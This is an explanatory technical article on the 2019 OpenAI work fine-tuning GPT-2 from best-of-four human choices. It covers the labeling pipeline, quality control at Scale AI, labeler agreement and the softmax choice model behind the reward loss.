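# Fine-tuning a language model with a reward learned from best-of-four human choices

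## The problem and the method in outline

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its output, for tasks where nobody can write down a formula for a good result. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (September 2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and six colleagues at OpenAI applied it to a large language model. They showed people four continuations of a text and asked which was best. They trained a network to predict the answers, and then trained the language model to write text that this network would score highly.

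### Language models and two ways to change them

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and at each point in a text it gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. GPT-2, the OpenAI model in this story, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The probability of a whole text is the product of the single steps. Writing ρ for the model and t₁, t₂ and so on for the tokens:

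ρ(t₁ t₂ … tₙ) = ρ(t₁) · ρ(t₂ | t₁) · … · ρ(tₙ | t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

A program produces text by drawing one token according to these probabilities, adding it to the text, and repeating. Given a prompt x, the model produces a continuation y with probability ρ(y|x). Pretraining is the long first phase, which adjusts the network's parameters to give higher probabilities to the tokens that come next in a very large collection of web pages.

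Many tasks can be framed as continuing a text. To get a summary, for example, one can give the model an article, add "TL;DR:" at the end, and let it continue. But a plausible continuation of a web page may be far from what a reader wants. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) compares two models' responses to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, a large pretrained model, named George W. Bush and then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had been through RLHF and other later training, gave the name and the dates in office and stopped.

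Fine-tuning means training a pretrained model further on a narrower task. In supervised fine-tuning, the usual kind, people supply examples of good output and the model learns to predict them token by token, as it did with web pages in pretraining. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) lists three problems with this approach. The training objective does not distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing a different synonym. It also trains the model to imitate the poor examples along with the good ones. And when the model generates text from its own earlier words, its output can drift away from the kind of text it was trained on.

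Reinforcement learning uses another signal, a number called the reward. A system acts, receives a reward, and changes so that actions with higher rewards become more likely. The rule by which it picks its actions is its policy, π. For a language model, the prompt is the situation and the whole continuation is the action, so the model receives a single reward at the end. Training aims to raise the average of r(x, y), where x is a prompt from the task and y is a continuation sampled from π. Ziegler and colleagues start π as an exact copy of ρ and keep ρ fixed as the reference model. Nobody has to write example answers for this kind of training, but it needs a source of rewards.

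### Why the reward had to come from people

Programmers can write the reward for a game of chess in a line or two of code, but they can't do this for the quality of a summary, so before 2019 researchers mostly used a substitute. The most common was ROUGE, a family of scores that count how many words or short word sequences a summary shares with one a person wrote for the same article. Reinforcement learning needs a reward that a computer can calculate millions of times, and ROUGE takes very little computation.

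Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, took a supervised summariser of news articles and trained it further with ROUGE as the reward. Its ROUGE-1 score, which counts single words, rose from 38.30 to 41.16. Human raters judged the readability of summaries of 100 articles on a scale from 1 to 10, and gave the supervised version 6.76 and the ROUGE-trained version 4.18. One of the ROUGE-trained model's summaries, about a Grand Prix that the driver Jenson Button failed to start, describes him finishing ahead of a rival and then trails off: "The race. To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." That summary scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, while the supervised model's summary of the same article scored 41.58.

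In the second half of this experiment, Paulus and colleagues mixed the ROUGE reward with the ordinary next-token objective. Readability rose to 7.04 and ROUGE-1 was 39.87, both above the supervised model's scores. So ROUGE was of some use as long as something else kept the text close to normal English. Ziegler and colleagues cite the first half as a reason to want human judgments, but the second half is also relevant to their design, since they too add a term that keeps the policy near ordinary text.

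Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, found out why ROUGE scores mislead. ROUGE ranks whole systems well when averaged over many documents, but it is bad at distinguishing a good summary from a mediocre one of the same article, which is the comparison a reinforcement learner depends on. They checked ROUGE against human ratings of 2,500 summaries, five for each of 500 articles. A summary counted as good if its average rating was at least 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1 and it was among the top two for its article. Only about 40% of the summaries rated good by ROUGE met that standard.

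ROUGE becomes a worse guide to human preferences as the summaries improve. In Stiennon and colleagues' data, ROUGE matched people's choices between two summaries about 57% of the time when a supervised model had written both. When the summaries came from a model trained on human feedback, the match fell to about 50%, no better than chance.

Ziegler and colleagues trained each policy on two million continuations, too many for people to score individually. They had 5,000 human judgments for their simpler tasks and 60,000 for the harder ones. If each judgment scored one continuation, even 60,000 would cover only one in 33. They instead used the judgments to train a second network, the reward model, which takes a prompt and a continuation and returns one number. The reward model then scores the policy's continuations.

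### Where the parts came from

Researchers were learning rewards from people and optimising them before they applied the method to language. In an early system called TAMER, people scored an agent's individual actions and a model learned to predict the scores. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled the idea up to modern neural networks. Their motivating example was a robot that has to scramble an egg. It is unclear how to turn the robot's sensor readings into a reward, and a simple reward will often produce behaviour that earns it but that people don't like.

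"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" used Atari games and simulated robots. A person watched two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and said which was better, that they were equal, or that they couldn't be compared. A reward model learned from these answers while the agent trained on the reward model's current predictions and produced new clips. Contractors took three to five seconds to judge a typical pair, and the experiments with human feedback took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. People judged less than 1% of what the agents did. With about an hour of feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a task for which nobody had a reward function.

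Ziegler and colleagues kept the central method of asking people to compare options and fitting a reward to their choices, but they replaced pairs of clips with sets of four pieces of text. They also started from a pretrained language model. An Atari agent begins by pressing buttons at random, so it has no skill to lose, but a pretrained model can already write English, and training it on a slightly wrong reward can destroy that ability.

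The remedy came from *Sequence Tutor* (2016), in which Jaques, Gu and colleagues fine-tuned a network trained on a collection of melodies to predict the next note. The network's own tunes wandered, so they rewarded it for following rules of music theory. Because such rules capture only part of what makes a tune pleasant, they also kept a fixed copy of the original network and subtracted a penalty from the reward as the new network moved away from the copy. The penalty is based on the KL divergence between the two networks' distributions, and the technique is known as KL control. Listeners rated the resulting melodies as more pleasing than the original network's. The same method raised the share of valid molecules from a network that writes chemical structures as strings of characters.

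Three years later Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, applied KL control to conversation. They based rewards on signs such as positive sentiment in what people typed to a chatbot, or how long people kept talking. They argued that asking users to press a button or file a report would not scale. Ziegler and colleagues borrowed the KL penalty but paid people, through the company Scale AI, to make explicit choices.

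Böhm and colleagues had meanwhile developed much the same plan for news summaries, and the two papers appeared in the same month. Theirs has the cleaner comparison of a learned reward with ROUGE, because they used one existing summariser and changed only the reward. Its summaries got an average human rating of 1.75 out of 3 when the reward was ROUGE. The average rose to 2.20 with a reward learned from the 2,500 rated summaries, while the ROUGE scores fell slightly. The test was small, with 20 articles and three raters, but the difference was statistically significant. Ziegler and colleagues wanted something more general, with several tasks, more human data, and a large pretrained model used both to generate text and to score it.

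### One prompt, four steps

Suppose, for example, that the task is to write a cheerful continuation of a story, and the prompt x is "Mara pushed open the door of the bakery."

**Sample.** The reference model ρ writes four continuations. They differ because each token is a random draw.

- y₀: "Warm air rolled out, and her aunt looked up and laughed."
- y₁: "The shelves were bare and dust lay on the till."
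- y₂: "She counted her coins and read the price list."
- y₃: "Nobody had worked there since the fire."

A paid human labeler reads the prompt and all four continuations and picks the most positive and happy one, here y₀. The record contains the prompt, the four continuations and the number of the chosen one. It doesn't include the order of the other three or how much better y₀ was.

The reward model r starts as a copy of the language model ρ, with a new final layer that outputs a single number instead of next-token probabilities. Training with a softmax loss raises the number for y₀ relative to those for y₁, y₂ and y₃. A single choice provides very little information, but after training on several thousand, r can give a sensible score to a continuation that no labeler has seen.

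**Train the policy.** The policy π, the copy of ρ that can change, writes one continuation for each prompt in a stream. Suppose it follows the bakery sentence with "Her aunt hugged her and handed her a warm roll", and r returns 1.4. Because π makes this sentence more likely than ρ would, the program subtracts a KL penalty, scaled by a constant β. If the penalty is 0.3, the final reward is 1.1. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) then adjusts π's parameters slightly to make continuations with high final rewards more likely, and the cycle repeats.

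The procedure can stop there, or it can repeat, with labelers judging new continuations from the updated policy and the researchers refitting r to the larger set of choices.

No person reads anything in the last step, so the result depends on what r has learned. This reward predicts which continuation a labeler would choose, rather than measuring cheerfulness. If labelers choose for a reason the researchers did not intend, r will learn to reward continuations that fit that reason, and π will be trained to produce them.

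### The model, the tasks and what came after

The language model was the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the blog post accompanying the paper, says the motive was safety. The researchers wanted to bring methods that had worked in games and simulators closer to machines talking with people, because people state their values in language. They chose four tasks, two on style and two on summarization.

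| Task | Prompt | Continuation | Labelers pick | Human choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Book excerpt, 32–64 tokens | 24 tokens | The most positive and happy | 5,000 |
| Descriptiveness | Book excerpt, 32–64 tokens | 24 tokens | The most vividly descriptive | 5,000 |
| TL;DR | Reddit post, up to 500 tokens | Up to 75 tokens | The best summary | 60,000 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | News article, up to 500 tokens | Up to 75 tokens | The best summary | 60,000 |

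The last column gives the number of human choices used to train the main model for each task; the researchers also trained other models on more or fewer choices. For the style tasks, they first fine-tuned GPT-2 on a corpus of books, so ρ for those tasks models book prose rather than general web text. The style tasks went well. The summarisation models mostly learned to copy sentences from the source, which the labelers liked but the researchers did not.

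This method led directly to the ones used to train chatbots. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues built OpenAI's InstructGPT, and they write in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) that their method follows Ziegler and colleagues and Stiennon and colleagues, with a round of supervised fine-tuning beforehand. OpenAI said that it trained ChatGPT with the same methods as InstructGPT. According to Lambert, by November 2026 RLHF had become one stage among several, developers were also training models on problems whose answers a program can check, and a number of recent recipes ended by merging several specialist models into one.

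## Sampling four continuations and asking people for the best

Each query to Scale AI contained a prompt x and four continuations, y₀ to y₃. Scale AI returned b, the index (0 to 3) of the continuation a labeler picked. Ziegler and colleagues stored each query and its answer as one record, (x, y₀, y₁, y₂, y₃, b).

### Preparing the texts

For the two style tasks, the program takes an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens from a book. The excerpt begins just after one period and ends at another, so that the labeler reads whole sentences. In one example from Ziegler and colleagues, three people walk up to a police station counter, where a constable is studying some papers.

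For the summarisation tasks, the program cuts a Reddit post or news article to 500 tokens, then back to the last line break. It adds a blank line and "TL;DR:" at the end, and puts "Article:" at the front of news articles.

The model then writes four continuations, of 24 tokens each for the style tasks and up to 75 for summaries. How much the four differ depends on a setting called the temperature, T. At each step the network gives every token in the vocabulary a score z, and the softmax rule turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum. The program divides the scores by T beforehand:

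P(token i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

With T = 1, the probabilities are the ones the model learned in pretraining. A lower T shifts probability toward the more likely tokens. A token twice as probable as another at T = 1 is 2.7 times as probable at T = 0.7 and four times as probable at T = 0.5. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.7 for the style tasks and TL;DR, and 0.5 for CNN/Daily Mail, because text sampled at a lower temperature was better. A lower temperature also makes the four options more alike, so the labeler's job is harder. The researchers built the division by T into the model, so ρ always refers to this sharpened version of GPT-2.

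A model that writes exactly 24 tokens will often stop mid-sentence. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a close reproduction of the original code, clearly shows the fix. The program finds the first period at or after token 16 and discards everything after it. If there is no period by token 24, the program rejects the sample and draws another (rejection sampling). Summaries need a line break between tokens 55 and 75, and the program cuts them there. So every sampled summary that labelers saw during training was at least about 55 tokens long, even when the post contained little to summarize.

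Ziegler and colleagues call the period rule a crude approximation of the end of a sentence. One of their printed samples stops after "I'm Detective Inspector Jones." without a closing quotation mark.

During reinforcement learning, a continuation without a period or line break in the right range gets a fixed score of −1, regardless of the reward model's output. The program does not redraw these failures, since the policy π would then get no signal to finish its sentences in the right place. The researchers scale the reward model so that continuations from ρ have a mean score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a failure scores one standard deviation below that mean.

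### What the labelers read

The instructions are short. For sentiment, labelers consider the moods of the characters and narrator and the mood that the events imply. They must treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative, even if it is cheerful. For descriptiveness, they ignore abstract facts and judge how many physical details there are about what the scene looks, sounds or smells like, and how vivid those details are.

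According to the instructions for both summarisation tasks, a good summary is useful, states the important points accurately and makes sense on its own. A bad one includes information that isn't in the text or, for news articles, a quotation that doesn't appear word for word in the article. The instructions don't discourage copying.

The style instructions also leave out whether a continuation makes sense or follows from the prompt. Ziegler and colleagues deliberately asked people only about style and relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

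Labelers also learned from example comparisons that the researchers had answered themselves. The paper gives the number of examples as about 100 in one passage and about 50 in the passage on the style tasks. Because these examples helped define the task, we can't tell from the written instructions alone exactly what the labelers thought they were choosing.

### Quality control at 5,000 labels an hour

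Scale AI's *How to Label 1M Data Points/Week* (2019) explains that OpenAI wanted to collect labels while the policy was training, which meant a delay of under 30 minutes and about 5,000 labels an hour. Scale therefore had to return each answer as soon as one person had given it, and could not follow its normal practice of sending each task through several people and holding back a batch until it was confident in the answers.

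Scale relied on benchmark questions instead. Its software took a small share of the tasks and gave each one to several trusted labelers. If almost all of them picked the same continuation, the task became a benchmark with that answer. Once there were enough benchmarks, Scale opened the project to its wider pool of freelancers and mixed benchmarks in with the real tasks so that people could not tell them apart. Freelancers who did badly on the benchmarks lost access to the project. If someone's work seemed to be slipping, the software sent that person more benchmarks.

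This method favours easy questions, because only questions with fairly clear answers get near-unanimous agreement. Scale accepted this because the aim was to remove people who were guessing or unqualified while leaving room for differences in taste. But someone can pass an easy test and still rush through the hard cases. The benchmarks also came from the reference model ρ, so people could spot them as training changed the policy's writing.

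For descriptiveness, Scale's audit found that quality had dropped and that labelers were spending less time on each task. The most descriptive option was very often the longest, so a labeler could pick the longest every time, pass the benchmarks and earn more per hour. This worked even though the truncation rule kept the options between 16 and 24 tokens long. Scale added benchmarks in which the longest option was wrong and gave them extra weight.

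Scale also had workers re-label, every day, a small sample that OpenAI's researchers had answered, and set alerts for unusual changes in agreement, speed or time per task. Scale wrote that benchmarks let it guarantee that no labels from people below its threshold would reach a customer. But Ziegler and colleagues reported that by the time the system identified a poor labeler, some of that person's answers had often gone into the reward model, and that the researchers frequently noticed a drop in quality only after a training run had ended. Their account is more convincing, because a person has to answer several benchmarks before anyone can judge them, and meanwhile their other answers were going out within half an hour. Scale itself says that this judgment took a long time in its first version.

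Ziegler and colleagues' counts of 5,000 and 60,000 labels leave out the benchmark answers and the work that Scale threw away. For a short training run, this uncounted labelling could easily exceed the labelling they used.

### How often people agreed

To measure agreement, Scale gave 5% of the queries to five labelers each. The repeated answers count towards the totals. Every 100 queries therefore produce 120 labels, 95 from the queries answered once and 25 from the five answered five times, so 5,000 labels cover only about 4,200 different queries.

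Afterwards, the researchers took 100 of the repeated queries for each of two tasks, using only texts from ρ, and two of the paper's authors answered each one. The table gives the probability that two people picked the same continuation out of four.

| Who is compared | Sentiment | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Two random choices | 25% | 25% |
| Two labelers | 38 ± 2% | 46 ± 2% |
| An author and a labeler | 44 ± 5% | 38 ± 5% |
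| Two authors | 62 ± 5% | 61 ± 5% |

The paper's main text contradicts this table. It reports that the authors agreed with Scale's labelers 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on TL;DR, but the table gives those figures for agreement between two labelers. Someone most likely copied the wrong row. The table is more reliable because it has a separate row for each kind of pair, with margins of error.

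The mix-up matters most for TL;DR. According to the table, labelers agreed with one another more often than with the researchers. That would happen if the labelers shared a standard that the researchers did not, such as favouring summaries copied from the post. The main text's figures don't show this pattern. The evidence isn't strong either way, since the margins of error almost touch (one range ends at 43% and the other starts at 44%).

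Even the authors, who wrote the instructions and had every reason to take care, disagreed almost two times in five. For the police station excerpt, Ziegler and colleagues print three continuations from ρ. In one, Pearl introduces herself and her friend Mike. In another, somebody asks to speak to the police officer, and the third opens with "Hello, can I help you?" Two careful people could easily disagree about which is happiest. Summaries are difficult for a different reason, because the labeler may have to choose between one that is accurate but misses the main point and one that covers everything but gets a name wrong. Ziegler and colleagues suggest asking people to describe what is wrong with a summary, or to correct it. Two people who disagree about which problem is worst might still agree that both problems are real.

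### Why four options

Ziegler and colleagues justify showing four continuations by noting that the labeler has to read and understand the prompt only once. With a prompt of P tokens and k continuations of L tokens each, the labeler reads P + kL tokens and gives an answer that carries at most log₂ k bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

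For TL;DR at the maximum lengths, P is 500 and L is 75:

- **Two options:** 500 + 2 × 75 = 650 tokens of reading, for at most 1 bit.
- **Four options:** 500 + 4 × 75 = 800 tokens of reading, for at most 2 bits.

So 23% more reading doubles the maximum information in one answer. The advantage is smaller for the style tasks, where the prompts are short. At their maximum lengths, a pair takes 112 tokens to read and a set of four takes 160, which is 43% more. Adding many more options would help little. By the same formula, the best number for TL;DR is about seven, but that yields only a tenth more information per token read than four does, and people would have to keep seven summaries in mind.

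These figures are upper limits because they assume that each option is equally likely to be the best and that the labeler always finds the best one. A labeler who picks at random still returns a number from 0 to 3, but that number contains no information about the texts.

A simple model gives a rough idea of how much information is lost to noise. Suppose one summary is best, and each labeler independently finds it with probability p and otherwise picks one of the other three at random. Two labelers then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)²/3. To match the 46% agreement for TL;DR, p must be about 65%, so each choice carries about 0.5 bits about which summary is best, a quarter of the maximum. The 38% agreement for sentiment gives about 0.3 bits. Even the authors' own choices, at 61% agreement, would carry only about 0.9 bits. Pairwise comparisons also lose information to noise, so these estimates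 don't establish which format is better value overall.

More labels can make up for random mistakes, which tend to cancel out over thousands of choices, but not for mistakes that many labelers share, such as always picking the longest option.

The number of tokens is also only a rough measure of the work. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text of 1,000 pairwise comparisons so that people had to move the mouse over the words to read them. Three people judged each comparison. They went back to the prompt in 26% of cases and reread some part of the text in 54%. They also skipped many words near the ends of responses, especially in the response they went on to reject. So people sometimes read a prompt more than once, and they may not finish every option. Most of those prompts were much shorter than a long Reddit post, and people compared two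 responses rather than four, but they probably also reread and skip text when choosing among four.

### Why the researchers gave up ratings

In an earlier version of the project, labelers rated continuations from 1 to 10. In principle, ratings give more information per label, because they can show that all four continuations are bad or that one is far better than the rest.

Good labelers used the scale differently from one another. One person's 6 might be another's 8, so the researchers had to adjust the scores before combining them, and even then the relation between two people's scales was noisy. These differences also made it hard to tell who was doing good work. If most scores were 7 or 8, someone could type 7 or 8 every time and pass the filter.

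Labelers also adjusted their standards during training as they got used to the policy's changing texts, so a 7 late in the run did not mean the same as a 7 at the start. Choices avoid this problem because the labeler compares only texts shown together. In early experiments, Ziegler and colleagues had also found that people struggled to make fine numerical distinctions consistently, and tests on artificial tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful as scores.

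*Peering Through Preferences*, a 2024 conference paper, compared the preferences implied by people's ratings with their direct rankings of responses. The two disagreed 60% of the time. People tended to give higher ratings to denser responses but preferred accuracy when comparing two side by side. If that is typical, changing from ratings to choices affects which qualities the reward model learns to score highly, as well as how precisely it learns them.

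### Agreement in later preference data

The way labelers were managed partly explains the low agreement in 2019. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues gave labelers detailed instructions and regular feedback, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. They collected labels in large batches, which left time for checks, and used pairs of summaries instead of sets of four. Labelers then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. These figures can't be compared directly with those from 2019, because chance agreement is higher for a pair (50%) than for a set of four. But labelers now agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with each other, whereas in 2019 they had agreed far less often on TL;DR. Scale still supplied some of the labelers, so a different workforce can't fully explain the improvement.

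Labelers disagree about taste even when they are closely supervised. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual answers in two collections of judgments about chatbot responses. People's preferences diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In a sample of these cases, disagreement over how long a response should be played a part in about two-fifths, and errors in the responses played a part in 14% from one collection and 24% from the other. More than three-quarters involved matters such as length, complexity or an unclear request. Most of the disagreement was not due to carelessness, and hiring better labelers would not remove it.

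Some recent datasets report much higher agreement, but the figure can depend on which answers were counted. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 40,000 comparisons that NVIDIA collected, mostly through Scale, and reports a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Each comparison had three to five labelers. Before calculating the figure, NVIDIA kept the three answers that agreed most and dropped the comparisons where even those were far apart. Zhang and colleagues got 0.39 for HelpSteer2, an earlier NVIDIA dataset, when they kept all the answers, and 0.27 for MultiPref. Without that kind of filtering, agreement still looked modest in 2025. In de Langis and colleagues' study, people chose the same response as the original labeler 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports 25 judgments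 on each of 500 pairs of answers to open-ended questions, and people were often split over which was better.

People don't always agree with themselves either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier answers. They chose the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. They did so 74% of the time when they had first rated one response much better, and 59% when they had rated it slightly better. The test was small, but it suggests that some of the disagreement between labelers comes from people who have no firm preference.

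Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that researchers should check whether people answer consistently before training on their answers. When they removed the least consistent people from a dataset of judgments about harm, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of the prompts. They accept that choices between clearly better and worse texts are probably stable, and the problem is likely to be smaller for cheerful stories than for moral questions. They also think it can be reasonable to train on a weak preference, such as picking one text over another in 75% of contexts. They worry about people who have no preference at all, or who are reacting to something irrelevant like the order of the options. Distinguishing these cases from weak preferences requires asking the same person more than once. Ziegler and colleagues sent their repeated queries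 to five different people, so their data can't show how often a labeler would have changed their own answer.

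## From a choice among four to a softmax loss

The stored records contain labelers' picks but no scores, so training a reward model on them takes some rule that connects rewards to picks. Ziegler and colleagues use the softmax rule. Write r₀ to r₃ for the rewards r(x, y₀) to r(x, y₃). The probability that the labeler picks continuation b is

P(b) = exp(r_b) / [exp(r₀) + exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) + exp(r₃)]

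The softmax function, which turned the language model's token scores into probabilities during sampling, here turns four rewards into the probabilities of four possible answers.

Training adjusts r so that the picks labelers actually made become probable. The loss for one record is the negative logarithm of the probability of the pick:

loss = −ln P(b) = ln[Σᵢ exp(rᵢ)] − r_b

The logarithm comes from maximum likelihood. If labelers answer independently, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of each answer, and taking logs turns the product into a sum. Lambert points out in *Reward Modeling* that raising the average log probability is a different goal from raising the average probability. The difference shows up when a model is confidently wrong. A model that gave the actual pick a 1% chance has a loss of 4.6 on that record, and one that gave it a 0.01% chance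 has a loss of 9.2, although the two probabilities differ by less than one percentage point.

Equation (1) in Ziegler and colleagues' paper leaves out the minus sign. The log of the pick's probability falls as the pick becomes less likely, so minimising the formula as printed would train r to give the chosen text the lowest reward. The formula has to be maximised instead. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) include the minus sign when they write the same loss in *RLHF and IIA*.

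### A worked example

Suppose the reward model gives four continuations the rewards 1.2, 0.3, 0.0 and −0.5, and the labeler picks the second, y₁.

| Continuation | Reward | exp(reward) | Probability | Gradient when the pick is y₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₀ | 1.2 | 3.320 | 0.529 | 0.529 |
| y₁ | 0.3 | 1.350 | 0.215 | −0.785 |
| y₂ | 0.0 | 1.000 | 0.159 | 0.159 |
| y₃ | −0.5 | 0.607 | 0.097 | 0.097 |

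The loss is −ln 0.215, or 1.54. A model that gives each option a probability of 25% has a loss of ln 4, or 1.39, whichever one the labeler picks. The reward model's loss is higher on this record because it favoured y₀. If the labeler had picked y₀, the loss would have been 0.64.

Even a perfect reward model can't get the loss close to zero when people's choices are noisy. If labelers picked these four texts with the probabilities in the table, a perfect model's average loss on the query would be 1.19, only 0.2 below the 1.39 it would get by giving all four texts equal probability. A reward model whose training loss drops from 1.39 and then flattens at 1.2 may therefore have learned most of what it could.

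The last column of the table is the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as each reward changes. It follows from the second form of the loss. Differentiating ln[Σ exp(rᵢ)] with respect to one reward gives that option's probability, and the term −r_b subtracts 1 for the option the labeler picked:

- **for the pick:** P(b) − 1
- **for each of the others:** P(i)

Training moves the rewards in the opposite direction to the gradient. With a step size of 0.1, y₁ rises from 0.300 to 0.378. y₀, which the model had wrongly favoured, falls the most, from 1.200 to 1.147, and the other two fall slightly. The probability of y₁ rises from 0.215 to 0.236, and the loss falls to about 1.45. In practice, the program changes the network's parameters rather than the rewards directly, so the scores of similar texts change too.

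A surprising choice has more influence than an expected one. If the labeler had chosen y₃, the gradient on its reward would have been −0.903, against −0.471 for choosing y₀. A mistaken click has the same effect as a deliberate choice of the same response, but no single choice can produce a gradient larger than 1 in magnitude on any reward.

Suppose hundreds of labelers answered the same query. Their gradients would cancel out exactly when each P(i) equalled the share of people who picked option i. So training moves the rewards toward whatever values make the model's probabilities match the observed shares. Most of Ziegler and colleagues' queries had only one answer, so the network has to match shares over groups of texts that it represents similarly. This matching causes the problems described later in the section, where the shares reflect something other than how much people like each text.

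### Where the rule comes from

Ziegler and colleagues don't derive the formula. Tang and Feng (2025) note in *Beyond Pairwise* that Ziegler's team treats it as a softmax loss and doesn't interpret it as a model of choice. But the formula has a long history as a model of choice. Psychologists call it the Luce choice rule, economists call it the logit model, and neuroscientists routinely call it softmax, according to Alós-Ferrer and Mihm in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*. It has two standard derivations.

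In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed the choice axiom, which implies that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what other options are available. For example, if people pick y₀ twice as often as y₁ when they see only those two, they still pick y₀ twice as often as y₁ when y₂ and y₃ are added.

The softmax rule follows in three steps. Take any option as a yardstick and call it a. For every other option i, let v(i) be the odds of picking i over a, and set v(a) = 1. By the axiom, the odds between i and j in any set must be v(i)/v(j). The probabilities in a set have to add up to 1, which leaves only one possibility:

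P(i) = v(i) / Σⱼ v(j)

If every option has some chance of winning, every v(i) is positive and has a logarithm, r(i). Substituting v(i) = exp(r(i)) into the choice rule gives the softmax rule. In the worked example, y₂ has reward 0, so v(y₂) = 1. The 3.320 beside y₀ therefore means that people would pick y₀ over y₂ with odds of 3.32 to 1.

The other derivation starts inside the chooser's head. The labeler feels some amount of liking for each continuation, equal to its reward plus a random disturbance, and picks the continuation with the highest total:

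uᵢ = rᵢ + εᵢ

Louis Thurstone used this picture in 1927 with disturbances from the normal distribution, the bell curve. Softmax requires the disturbances to be independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, which has a longer tail on the right. The probability that a standard Gumbel disturbance is below t is exp(−exp(−t)).

Continuation b wins with total u if its own total is u and the other three are all lower. Multiply the probability density for the first event by the three probabilities for the others, and add up over all values of u. Because the exponents add, the product is simple. With A = Σ exp(rᵢ),

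P(b) = ∫ exp(r_b − u) · exp(−A·exp(−u)) du

Substituting s = exp(−u) turns this into exp(r_b) times the integral of exp(−A·s) from zero to infinity. That integral equals 1/A, so the result is exp(r_b)/A, which is the softmax rule again. Economists call this the multinomial logit model and associate it mainly with Daniel McFadden. According to *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* (2009), he proved the converse in 1974, that the logit formula implies this kind of disturbance.

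Whether the converse holds depends on how many options people see. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, showed that when people only compare pairs, other noise distributions also produce Luce's probabilities. When they also choose among three options, only Gumbel noise does. Luce had calculated that for pairs, normal noise gives almost the same predictions. The exact shape of the noise therefore hardly matters for pairs, but modeling a choice among four depends more on the assumption that the noise is Gumbel.

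The disturbance can represent one person's wavering between texts or differences between people. Xu and colleagues give the example of recipes, where each recipe has a desirability shared by all diners plus a personal bonus that varies between diners. In both cases the disturbances must be independent across options, so whatever makes a labeler like one continuation more than usual doesn't affect how much they like the other three. This is a strange assumption for two continuations that are nearly the same.

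### The case of two options

With only two continuations, the rule becomes

P(i beats j) = exp(rᵢ) / [exp(rᵢ) + exp(rⱼ)]

Dividing top and bottom by exp(rᵢ) gives

P(i beats j) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(rᵢ − rⱼ))]

This is the Bradley–Terry model, the usual basis for training reward models on pairs. Its predictions depend only on the difference in reward. In the worked example, the reward for y₀ is 0.9 higher than for y₁, so the model predicts that a labeler shown just those two would pick y₀ 71% of the time. The odds are 2.46 to 1, the same as the ratio of their probabilities in the set of four (0.529 to 0.215).

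A reward model trained only on choices from sets of four also predicts choices from pairs, though no labeler ever saw a pair on its own. Those predictions are right only if Luce's axiom holds.

### No zero point

Adding 5 to all four rewards in the example multiplies every exponential by exp(5). This factor cancels in the division, so the probabilities and the loss don't change. The amount added can differ from prompt to prompt: for any function c(x), the reward models r(x, y) and r(x, y) + c(x) fit the choices equally well. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, find the same ambiguity when they work out which rewards can be recovered from choices between pairs.

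Labelers only compared continuations of the same prompt, so rewards are comparable only within a prompt. If a continuation of a wedding scene scores 0.4 and a continuation of a funeral scene scores 1.2, that doesn't mean the second is more cheerful. The loss also can't reflect that all four options were bad.

For most of the training this does no harm, because the policy π doesn't choose its prompts, and adding the same amount to every continuation of a prompt doesn't change which one is best. But the missing zero could matter when a continuation fails to end in the right range, because it then gets a fixed score of −1. If c(x) is low for a certain kind of scene, so that ordinary continuations score around −2, the failed continuation would score higher than a proper one. Ziegler and colleagues normalise the reward, but over all prompts together, which can't remove differences between prompts.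 They don't report a problem of this kind, and the network may well keep c(x) fairly even, though nothing in the loss makes it do so.

### Noise sets the scale

*Discrete Choice Modeling* (Betancourt, 2026) shows that if the noise in the Gumbel derivation is σ times as wide, the choice probabilities depend only on r/σ. Doubling both the rewards and the noise therefore has no observable effect. The softmax loss fixes σ at 1, so the reward model measures the gaps between rewards in units of the labelers' noise, and careless labelers produce smaller gaps.

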